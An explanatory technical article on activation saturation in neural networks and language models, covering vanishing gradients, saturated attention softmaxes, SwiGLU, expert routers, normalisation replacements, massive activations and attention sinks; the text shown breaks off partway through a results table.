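# Activation saturation in large training runs and what it means for knowing a model before release

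## What saturation is in a neural network

A component of a neural network is saturated when its output barely responds to changes in its input. Researchers have studied saturation since at least 1991, mainly because it slows or stalls training. For developers of large language models, a further question is whether saturation that builds up over a long training run can leave them with a wrong or incomplete understanding of the model they are about to release.

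### The working parts

A neural network is a large numerical function made of smaller ones called units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called its activation function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the network's input and its output are called hidden layers. If every activation function were a straight line, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can.

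Training adjusts the network's weights, which start out random. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this step many times, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

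### A slope near zero

A unit is saturated when the derivative of its output with respect to its summed input is near zero. This derivative is the slope of the activation function at that input. The same definition applies to larger components, such as the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

The logistic function, f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), called the "sigmoid" in older literature, maps any sum s to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, f(s) × (1 − f(s)), peaks at 0.25 when the sum is 0 and falls to about 0.0066 at a sum of 5 and about 0.000045 at 10. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.23, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases the output by only 0.004.

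Other curves flatten at different speeds. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1. The softsign, s/(1 + |s|), has the same range as tanh but approaches its limits much more slowly.

| Summed input | Logistic output | Logistic slope | Tanh slope | Softsign slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 0.028 |
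| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000000008 | 0.0083 |

The survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) uses "soft saturate" for curves whose slope reaches zero only in the limit, as all three of these do, and "hard saturate" for curves whose slope is exactly zero over some range of inputs. During training, a tiny slope still lets a little correction through, while a slope of exactly zero blocks it entirely.

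Saturation reduces the information a unit passes forward and slows the learning of its weights. A logistic unit gives the next layer nearly the same number whether its summed input is 6 or 9, so whatever distinguished those two cases is almost gone from its output. During training, the gradient for a weight is the product of the error signal reaching the unit from the layers above, the slope of the unit's activation function, and the input that the weight multiplies. At a sum of 5, the slope is about one thirty-eighth of its value at 0, so the weights feeding the unit hardly change. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes this as a weight matrix that "freezes or learns slowly". Because the unit's incoming weights helped saturate it, the unit tends to stay saturated.

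A flat slope on some inputs isn't necessarily a defect, because a unit with an output close to 0 or 1 separates inputs clearly. If every unit stayed on the straight middle part of the curve, the network would compute little more than a linear function.

### How small slopes multiply

The error signal travels from the output layer back to the first layer, and at each unit it is multiplied by the unit's slope and the weight on the connection. The signal can shrink at every step, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. For example, in a network with ten layers of logistic units, if every slope is 0.25 and every weight on the path is 1, the signal arrives at 0.25^10 of its original size, or about one millionth.

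That figure is the best case, because every unit in the example sits at the steepest point of its curve and none is saturated. If the same ten units each had a sum of 5, the factor would drop to roughly 10^(−22). Gradients can therefore vanish without saturation, though saturation makes the problem far worse.

Hochreiter (1991), in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, calculated how quickly the error shrinks as it passes back through a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations back in as inputs at the next time step. Unrolled in time, such a network is a very deep network with one layer per step. In many of his trials, the activations of logistic units ranged between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a mean slope of 0.22. The weights started with an average size of 0.1, so the error along any single path was multiplied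 by about 0.022 at each step. He also found that the weights usually grew slowly during training, and that with larger weights the activations often lay close to 0 or 1, where the slope is lower. His calculation left out this drop in slope, so his curves understate how much the error shrinks in a saturated network.

Hochreiter's later article in English, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, explains why making the weights bigger doesn't solve the problem. The logistic slope never exceeds 0.25, so multiplying it by any weight smaller than 4 gives a factor below 1. A weight larger than 4 also multiplies the unit's input, which pushes the sum onto the flat part of the curve and reduces the slope. For a unit with no bias and one input of 0.5, a weight of 4 gives a sum of 2 and a factor of 0.42. A weight of 10 gives a sum of 5 and a factor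 of 0.066, and a weight of 20 reduces the factor to 0.0009. No weight gets this unit's factor above about 0.45.

Real networks have many paths, and their contributions add up. Extra units can enlarge the total, but the contributions differ in sign and partly cancel. Hochreiter could guarantee that the total decays exponentially only under a stricter condition, that every weight is smaller than 4 divided by the number of units. If the weights are large on paths where the slopes stay steep, the product can grow exponentially, and training becomes unstable.

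His article includes a test in which a network must remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. One conventional training method succeeded in at best 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. Long short-term memory, an architecture with units that keep the error signal at constant strength, succeeded in every trial at a gap of 100. The test confirms that the signal is lost over long gaps, but it does not show how much of the loss is due to saturation and how much even unsaturated logistic units would cause.

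### Which layers saturated, and when

For that, one has to look at the activations during training. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained image classifiers with one to five hidden layers of a thousand units each, and recorded the activations at intervals on a fixed set of 300 test images. Their main dataset consisted of small computer-drawn pictures of one or two shapes, in nine classes, and they saw similar behaviour on three other datasets.

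In a network with logistic units and four hidden layers, the top hidden layer's outputs fell almost immediately to their lower limit of 0, and learning slowed throughout the network. Around epoch 100, the top layer began to come out of saturation without any intervention, while the first hidden layer began to saturate. Glorot and Bengio called the top layer's recovery a big surprise, and it never happened with five hidden layers.

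One hypothesis for why logistic networks get stuck is that the hidden layers compute something close to random early in training, so their activations don't help pick the right class. The output layer does better by relying on its biases, which it can adjust quickly, and the gradient pushes the unhelpful activations towards 0. This does no harm in a tanh unit, whose curve is steepest at 0, but a logistic unit's curve is flat there, so the top hidden layer blocks the gradient that would have made the lower layers useful. The hypothesis fits well with the finding that logistic networks did not get stuck when they started from weights learned in an earlier, unsupervised phase, which had already made their hidden layers useful.

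Tanh networks avoided that problem but still saturated, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up one layer at a time. The two researchers had no explanation for this order. In softsign networks, all the layers changed together and saturated less. By the end of training, many of their activations had absolute values between 0.6 and 0.8, where the curve bends and the unit is non-linear but its slope is still large enough for learning.

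On the shapes data, with five hidden layers, the final test error was 82.61% for logistic units, 27.15% for tanh and 16.27% for softsign. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the errors were 2.21%, 1.76% and 1.64% respectively. The damage from saturation was slight on MNIST but very large on the shapes data, where the researchers reported heavy saturation during learning.

### Why the original problem receded

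The same paper offered a partial fix. Starting weights were customarily drawn at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the size of the previous layer. Glorot and Bengio showed that in layers of equal width this choice cuts the variance of the backward signal to a third at each layer, which leaves about 0.4% after five layers. To keep the variance steady both forward and backward, they drew the weights from a wider range, between −√6/√(n + m) and √6/√(n + m), where m is the size of the layer the weights lead into. This lowered the error of tanh networks on the shapes data from 27.15% to 15.60%. The derivation assumes that every unit begins on the straight part of its curve and that the weights are independent of the activations. Both assumptions fail once training is under way, so good initial weights help a run start well but don't guarantee that it will continue that way.

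The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaced the curve with a function that outputs the unit's sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so the slopes along a path of ten active units multiply to exactly 1. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep rectifier networks reached their best performance on purely supervised tasks with large labelled datasets without the unsupervised pre-training that deep networks had seemed to need.

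By the definition used here, ReLU units saturate hard on the negative side. Some papers, including *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, conclude that ReLU units do not saturate, because the slope does not flatten for large positive sums. The output value alone is a poor guide to saturation, since an output of 0 is on the flat part of a ReLU but at the steepest point of tanh. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore uses a separate criterion for each family of curves: closeness to −1 or 1 for tanh, near-zero output for ReLU, and low output compared with the rest of the batch for smoother variants of ReLU such as Swish.

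Normalisation layers reduce saturation by rescaling the numbers inside the network, typically to mean 0 and variance 1. A logistic or tanh unit that receives sums on that scale will seldom receive one as large as 5. The layers usually also include multipliers that training can adjust, so this too is a strong tendency rather than a guarantee. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give the error signal a route that bypasses the activation functions.

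*Revise Saturated Activation Functions* (Xu, Huang and Li, 2016) disputes the standard account of what went wrong. It proposed that the logistic function trains badly partly because of its slope near the origin, and showed that a suitably rescaled version does about as well as tanh. A version of tanh with a penalty on its negative part matched or beat ReLU in deep convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Xu, Huang and Li took these results to contradict the view that saturation causes slow convergence. The ten-layer arithmetic gives them some support, because even the logistic function's maximum slope of 0.25 shrinks gradients severely in a deep stack. But their results show only that functions that can saturate may train well, not that units stuck on the flat part learn at a normal rate. The stalled top layer in the 2010 experiments is evidence that such units do not.

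### Saturated on which inputs?

The slope depends on the sum, which depends on the input as well as the weights. For example, suppose a logistic unit has a single input, a weight of 2 and no bias. On a dataset whose values run from −0.5 to 0.5, its sums stay between −1 and 1 and its slope never falls below 0.19. On a dataset whose values run from 4 to 6, its sums lie between 8 and 12 and its slope is at most about 0.0003. The unit is therefore responsive on the first dataset and saturated on the second, even though its weight is the same.

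*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) measures saturation in a network of tanh units fitted to data on the structure of the proton. It defines a layer's saturation as one minus the average slope of its units, so the value is 0 when the layer behaves linearly and approaches 1 as it saturates. Saturation was negligible at all values of the input x when the network's parameters were small, but significant when they were larger. It was especially significant at small x, because the network also receives the logarithm of x, which is largest in magnitude there. A single average over all x would have hidden this variation with x.

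*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a ReLU unit inactive if it outputs zero on every training example. Such a unit could still have a positive sum on other data, so a saturation figure depends on both the unit and the inputs. The 2010 measurements describe those networks on those 300 test images, and a different 300 might have put other units on the flat part of the curve.

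## Where saturation occurs in a language model

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block usually has a normalisation layer before it and a residual connection around it. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

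Many steps in a language model are linear. Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix and adding two vectors both have the same slope at every input, so neither can saturate. Saturation can occur only in the non-linear parts, which are the softmaxes, gates, activation functions and normalisation layers.

### The softmax in attention

An attention block contains several heads. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices, which yield a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token in view, and each comparison gives one score, the attention logit. The softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into weights,

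pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)),

and the head outputs the average of the values under these weights.

If one token's logit rises slightly, that token's weight p rises at the rate p(1 − p). This is the slope of the logistic function, and *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* (2021) derives the same maximum of 0.25. The weight q of any other token falls at the rate p × q. When one weight is close to 1, the others are close to 0, so all these products are tiny. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) points out that the gradient then vanishes for every token.

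| Logits | Weights | Derivative of each weight with respect to its own logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.08 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.000045, 0.000000002 | 0.000045, 0.000045, 0.000000002 |

The second set of logits is the first multiplied by ten, so the ranking is the same, but the derivative of the top weight is about 4,900 times smaller. Adding 1 to the top logit raises its weight from 0.67 to 0.84 in the first case, and from 0.99995 to 0.99998 in the second.

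A softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so large logits don't saturate it by themselves. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. With two tokens, the softmax is the logistic function of the gap.

A saturated attention head almost stops learning which token to select, but it can still learn what to pass along from that token. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) uses the chain rule to show that the gradients for the query and key matrices both contain the softmax derivative as a factor, while the gradient for the value matrix does not. For the two-token case, *LASER* (2024) gives the gradient at the logits as (v₁ − v₂) × p(1 − p), where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens' values. The gradient therefore also disappears when the two tokens have the same value, even without saturation.

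Weights that spread evenly over many tokens have small derivatives too. If 1,000 tokens have a weight of 0.001 each, each weight's derivative is about 0.001. *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024) estimates that the gradient reaching any one of k equally weighted items shrinks as 1/k². But an evenly spread softmax responds strongly when many logits change together. Adding 1 to half of them raises their combined weight from 50% to 73%. With logits of 20, 10 and 0, adding 1 to both of the lower logits reduces the top weight by only 0.00008. An even spread is therefore not saturation in the sense used here, although a test that measures one derivative at a time could fail to distinguish the two.

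### A head that always selects the right token

Suppose an attention head matches each pronoun to the noun it refers to, and in every sentence it gives the correct noun a weight of 0.99995. Its softmax is saturated by definition, even though the head works perfectly.

Small changes in the logits have almost no effect on a saturated attention head, but its output can still vary a great deal from text to text. If the noun it attends to is in a different position in another sentence, the logits change by ten or more and the weight moves to the new position. Saturation makes the head more reliable, because small disturbances in the logits don't mix the values of irrelevant tokens into the output.

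Something like this happens in trained models. For *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) trained small language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, and then multiplied all the weights by a large constant. This pushes every softmax to its limit, and in these models it barely changed the direction of the internal vectors. Most heads then drew on either about one position or about 41, roughly the average number available. The heads that drew on about 41 were computing a plain average. Drawing on one position is useful for retrieving an item, and averaging is useful for counting.

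Theorists call both of these "saturated attention". *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) defines saturated attention as attention that spreads its weight evenly over all the positions that tie for the highest score. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that an ordinary softmax can approximate this arbitrarily closely. This usage conflicts with the definition by slope, because an ordinary softmax is most sensitive when two tokens tie at a weight of 0.5 each, where the derivative reaches its maximum of 0.25.

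Saturation does the pronoun head no harm as long as it selects the correct noun, since it needs no correction. If it gave the same weight of 0.99995 to the wrong noun, the error signal would be large, but the softmax would multiply it by 0.000045 on its way to the query and key weights, and the mistake would tend to persist. The slope is the same in both cases, so saturation alone doesn't show whether a head has learned its task or is stuck.

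### Heads that need to do nothing

Because softmax weights sum to 1, a head can't easily output zero when no token in view is relevant. Many trained models put the surplus weight on the first token, called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on one task built around a trigger token, a softmax model with low loss must have a strong sink at every position without the trigger. A trained one-head model matched the prediction, with nearly all of its attention on the first position and negligible variation over 1,000 test examples. With the softmax replaced by a ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the model did about as well with no sink. The softmax saturates in this case because the task and the normalisation together require it.

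A newer design gives the head another way to output nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token's vector. The gate can saturate near 1, where it passes the output unchanged, or near 0, where it removes the output and most of the gradient that would have reached the head through the gate.

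In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average gate value was 0.116, and most values were close to 0. Adding the gates lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761, and cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a version whose gates could only take values between 0.5 and 1. Its perplexity was 5.900, and the first token still received 45.1% of attention. Much of the improvement in perplexity, and the large drop in attention to the first token, therefore seem to depend on gates that can close almost completely. The design appears to move some of the saturation from the softmax to the gate. A gate that is closed for one token can still open for the next, because its value depends on the token. When the researchers removed that dependence, perplexity was 5.917 and the first token still received 36.4%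 of attention.

### SwiGLU

The feed-forward blocks of many open language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU. It computes two weighted sums of the same input, a gate g and a value u, and outputs SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) is g times the logistic function of g.

| Gate sum g | SiLU output | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| −5 | −0.033 | −0.027 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 1.03 |
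| 10 | 9.9995 | 1.0004 |

SwiGLU saturates softly when a token's gate sum g is very negative. Its output hardly responds to g, because the SiLU slope is near zero, or to u, because SiLU(g) itself is near zero. The weights that produce g and u therefore receive very little gradient from that token.

For positive gate sums, the logistic factor flattens at 1, but the unit's output keeps growing because g multiplies that factor. When g and u are both 10, the output is about 100, and when both are 20, it is about 400. *PowLU* (2026) attributes outliers during training to this roughly quadratic growth, and these outliers can exceed the range of low-precision number formats. They can occur without large weights. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports no significant difference in the size of either sum between its model's feed-forward blocks with outliers and the normal ones. The huge outputs came from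 the two sums lining up on a very small number of dimensions.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested whether a language model needs an activation function that grows without limit. Suppressing large positive gate values in already trained SwiGLU models affected them noticeably. But models trained from the start with a gate that closes again on the positive side came close to SwiGLU's performance at both sizes tested. Training seems to adapt a network to the activation function it has, so the effect of flattening depends on whether it was present from the start.

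### Routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward block contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In the common design, the router multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get one score per expert, applies a softmax, and uses the experts with the highest probabilities. As in attention, if one expert's score exceeds the rest by 10, its probability is close to 1, and the derivatives of all the probabilities are close to 0. The block still runs several experts, but one supplies nearly all of the output.

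The selection step adds further flatness, because a small change in the scores does not change which experts are selected unless two are nearly tied at the cut-off.

*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a router can be saturated even when it spreads its tokens evenly over all the experts. Developers commonly check for an even load, but this check doesn't rule out saturation. For example, if each of 128 experts receives 1/128 of the tokens, and the router gives each token a probability of almost 1 on a single expert, the load is perfectly balanced but the router is saturated on every token.

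Huang and colleagues used 64 prompts to measure how evenly the routers of several open models spread probability across experts for each token. For most models, the average entropy was between 78% and 94% of the maximum. For the two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was about 49%. In a router with 128 experts, 94% corresponds to an even spread over about 98 experts, and 49% to an even spread over about 11. So the average router in these models is far from saturated. But in the DeepSeek models entropy fell steeply with depth, and in the deepest layers the probability was concentrated on a small group of experts. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is a stable feature of the design or a by-product of training.

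That result is harder to interpret for some models, because the researchers applied a softmax to every model's scores and some routers don't use one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a sigmoid router where DeepSeek-V2 had a softmax, as *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026) notes. A sigmoid router passes each expert's score through its own logistic function, which saturates according to the size of that score alone. For such a router, entropy computed through a softmax describes the scores and may misstate how flat the actual weights are.

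The phrase "router saturation" also has an unrelated meaning. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) uses it for the overlap between the experts a router selects at a given checkpoint and those it selects at the end of training. A router can reach 100% on that measure while its probabilities remain nearly even.

### Normalisation layers and their replacements

Normalisation layers reduce saturation elsewhere, but their own outputs can also saturate. RMSNorm, a common version in language models, divides each number in a token's vector by the root mean square of the whole vector. If a vector has 4,096 numbers, all equal to 1, and one of them grows, the output for that number rises from 1 to 39 when the number reaches 50, and to 63.5 when it reaches 500. The output can never exceed 64, the square root of 4,096. At 500 its slope is only 0.002, and the other 4,095 outputs have shrunk from 1 to 0.13.

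In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw this flattening in trained image and speech models. They plotted the outputs of normalisation layers against the inputs, and in the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layers squashed the few extreme values, such as those beyond ±50 in an image classifier.

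They then replaced each normalisation layer with a function that they called Dynamic Tanh,

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single number that training adjusts, and γ and β rescale and shift the output. Unlike RMSNorm, it handles each number in the vector independently. They trained models of the LLaMA design with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the final loss was within 0.01 of the RMSNorm versions at every size. The squashing turned out to be essential. Without tanh, image classifiers reached about 60% accuracy and then diverged, while with it the larger one reached 82.5%.

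α multiplies the input, so it determines whether a given input lands on the flat part of the tanh curve. If α is 0.8, an input of 10 lands at 8, where the slope is less than one millionth. If α is 0.2, the same input lands at 2, where the slope is 0.07. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller starting values of α. The best values were 0.8 in the attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.2 and 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

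The position of the flat part also matters. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested many such curves on an image classifier. Curves with flat ends generally did slightly better than curves that kept rising, and curves that rose too fast made training fail. A flat stretch around zero reduced accuracy more as it widened, and training diverged once it ran from −3 to 3. Most activations are near zero, so a flat centre blocks most of the signal, while flat ends affect only the outliers. The paper's preferred curve, Derf, is based on the error function, another S-shaped curve. In GPT-2, a small language model, Derf and standard normalisation both reached a validation loss of 2.94, compared with 2.97 for Dynamic Tanh.

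Normalisation and Dynamic Tanh still treat outliers somewhat differently. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function, the dynamic inverse square root unit, which flattens more gradually than tanh and treats outliers more like normalisation does.

Researchers disagree about how risky the flat ends of the curve are. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) warns that Dynamic Tanh may be more prone to vanishing gradients than normalisation, since nothing in the design of α guarantees stability, and proposes a variant that sets the input range from each token's statistics. The LLaMA runs showed no such failure, but they used 200 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3, so they don't show what would happen in a longer run. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) treats heavy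 saturation as a good sign. It recommends continuing with Dynamic Tanh if more than 43% of the inputs are on the flat part of the curve after 500 training steps, arguing that the squashing can limit overfitting. The rule was right in 9 of 12 small tests, and in 9 of 14 once two harder ones were included. That is weak support for the rule, but it is some evidence that high saturation isn't a fault in itself.

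### The output probabilities

The final softmax works on the scores of the whole vocabulary, and it saturates whenever the model is nearly certain of the next token. This does little harm during training because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and the logarithm cancels the softmax's small slope. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p for any other, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

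The earlier scores of 20, 10 and 0 could also be a model's output scores for a vocabulary of three tokens. If the first token is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is −0.000045, and the weights hardly change. If the second is correct, the derivatives with respect to the first two scores are almost exactly 1 and −1, so a confident mistake gets nearly the strongest correction possible. An attention head lacks this safeguard because no logarithm follows its softmax.

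The probabilities, however, barely change in absolute terms, which matters to anyone who judges a model by them. If the third score rises from 0 to 5, the third token becomes almost 150 times more likely, yet its probability is still only 0.0000003 and the top probability remains 0.99995. The change is easy to see in the third token's log-probability, which rises by 5, but it is practically invisible in the probabilities or in a modest number of sampled outputs.

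## Conditions that resemble saturation

Outputs stuck at zero, enormous activations and attention fixed on a single token can all occur with or without saturation. Saturation means that a component's output barely responds to small changes in its input, so researchers can check for it by changing the input slightly and measuring how far the output moves.

### Dead and dormant units

A dead unit outputs zero, or nearly zero, on every input in a test. "Dormant" is a looser term, usually for a unit whose average output is very small compared with the rest of its layer.

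A dead ReLU unit is saturated, because its slope is zero wherever its sum is negative. In other units, the two conditions can occur separately. A tanh unit that outputs 0.9999 on every input is saturated but not dead. A tanh unit whose incoming weights and bias have all shrunk to zero is dead, but its slope is well above zero, so it isn't saturated and training can still revive it.

Saturation can also keep a unit dead. If one large training step makes a ReLU unit's bias so negative that its sum is below zero on every example, its weights receive no gradient. The unit then keeps outputting zero unless earlier layers change enough to raise the sum above zero again.

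*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the units never activated on a large, varied collection of text. Either nothing can activate these units, or they respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the text. Testing on more text can help distinguish these cases, but it can't rule out a rare pattern. For example, a unit that activates on one token in ten million has about a 90% chance of never activating in a test of a million tokens.

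An attention head can be dormant on one kind of text but active on another. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many tokens in computer code but concentrates its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text. Anyone who tested the head only on Wikipedia text would conclude that it does nothing.

### Massive activations

A massive activation is very large both in absolute terms and relative to the same token's other activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed the usual criterion of a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 where the median was 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 activations qualified. The thresholds suit large models better than small ones. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive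 Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) found a similar spike in a 14-million-parameter model at only 83 times the median. They also showed that such spikes are absent at the start of training and develop during it.

Massive activations look saturated because they hardly vary. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The rest of the network depends on these few values, but only as constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model's mean accuracy on five standard tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%. When they set the values to zero instead, accuracy fell to 36.75%.

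An output can be constant because the component's response is flat or because its input never changes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to an unchanging input. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Each early attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards one direction, s. An early feed-forward block then outputs roughly λ(s · h)² in a few coordinates, where h is the token's normalised vector and λ is a very large constant. This block is very responsive, since a 10% rise in the projection of h on s raises the output by 21%. In the seven models they examined, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary triggered a massive activation when placed first.

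The value then persists because of the residual connections. Every block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Adding 1 to a coordinate of 10,000 gives 10,001. The slope is 1 at any size, so a huge value in the residual stream is not itself saturated. In the middle of the network, what the blocks add to these coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation, so the activation remains until one or more blocks near the end cancel it.

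But each block normalises the vector before using it, and there the huge value does flatten the response. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1, and raise one of them to 10,000. The root mean square becomes

√((10,000² + 4,095) / 4,096) ≈ 156,

so normalisation shrinks every ordinary coordinate from 1 to about 0.0064. Doubling an ordinary coordinate now changes the block's input by 0.0064, where before it would have changed it by almost 1. The large coordinate itself comes out just below its limit of 64, where the slope is almost zero. Normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, but this constant is the same for all tokens. It can't restore the ordinary coordinates of this token without enlarging them in every other token too.

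Normalisation treats each token separately, so the flattening affects only the few tokens that carry a massive activation, but it affects them severely. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations had almost the same vector after normalisation, so most of the information about the particular word was gone.

The division by 156 also weakens gradients. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove that normalisation can multiply a gradient by at most the largest learned constant divided by the root mean square, or 1/156 in the example if the constants are all 1. They argue that this effect causes massive activations to develop during training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients flow back to it, and the researchers found that the gradient there was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next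 31 tokens. When they weakened these gradients in another way, the massive activations shrank, but later tokens still attended to the first one.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) objects that this account only sets a minimum size for the activation. The account includes no penalty for exceeding that minimum, so it does not predict that the activation will peak or decline during training.

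### A survey of 27 open checkpoints

The largest of these values vary enormously between recent models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 checkpoints from eight model families on the same 5,000 samples, about 19.5 million tokens of web text, science, code, reference works and other material. Their main comparison covers 24 checkpoints, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions. They recorded the largest absolute activation in the embeddings, the residual stream, the attention and feed-forward outputs, the gate sums and the final normalisation. In 22 of the 24 checkpoints, the maximum was in the residual stream.

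The maximum ranged from just over 100 in two Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. It usually grew with model size within a family, but depended far more on the family than on size. It rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then dropped sharply in Qwen3.5.

By the survey's count, 20 of the 24 main checkpoints meet the 2024 criterion for massive activations. Three of the four exceptions are Qwen3.5 models with small activations overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a peak of 7,968, but the median for that token is 13.9, so the ratio of peak to median is only about 570. The count may be slightly high, because the values listed for two of the 20, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, give ratios of about 59 and 740. Any activation that meets the criterion in those models must be one that isn't listed.

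In two pairs of Qwen models in the survey, the mixture-of-experts model had a much lower peak than a dense model of similar total size, in which every token uses all the parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512, while the dense Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, or 23.4 times as high. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the factor was 14.0. Sparse routing may lower the peak, but both pairs come from one developer, and not every mixture-of-experts model in the survey had a low peak. gpt-oss-20b reached at least 43,008, more than any Qwen model.

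The survey includes four checkpoints from a single Ling-mini training run. The maximum was 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens, 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion. It rose steadily, by 34% in total while the number of training tokens quadrupled, but this increase is tiny compared with the differences between model families.

Chen, Tian and colleagues measured the sizes of activations, not slopes, so their results don't show how far any layer's response has flattened. The amount of flattening depends on how the peak activation compares with the token's other activations and on how many coordinates the vector has, so it can differ greatly between two models with the same maximum.

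### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that take up a head's surplus attention weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) introduced a common way to detect them, which measures the share of heads whose average weight on a given token exceeds a threshold. Later studies often set the threshold at 0.3.

A head can pass this test without being saturated. At a weight of 0.3, the softmax derivative is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25. At a weight of 0.99, it is about 0.01. A head's average weight doesn't show whether it is saturated either. A head that averages 0.5 on the first token might give it 0.5 every time, where the softmax is most sensitive, or alternate between nearly 0 and nearly 1, where it is nearly flat. To distinguish these cases, one has to compute p(1 − p), where p is the weight, for each token before averaging.

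Massive activations can lead to saturated attention sinks. Normalisation makes the first token's vector nearly the same in every text, so its key is nearly constant too. If a head's queries point towards that key, the first token's logit is reliably higher than the rest, and a wide enough gap saturates the softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys were smaller than those of other tokens, and attributed the sink to the angle between query and key.

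But sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
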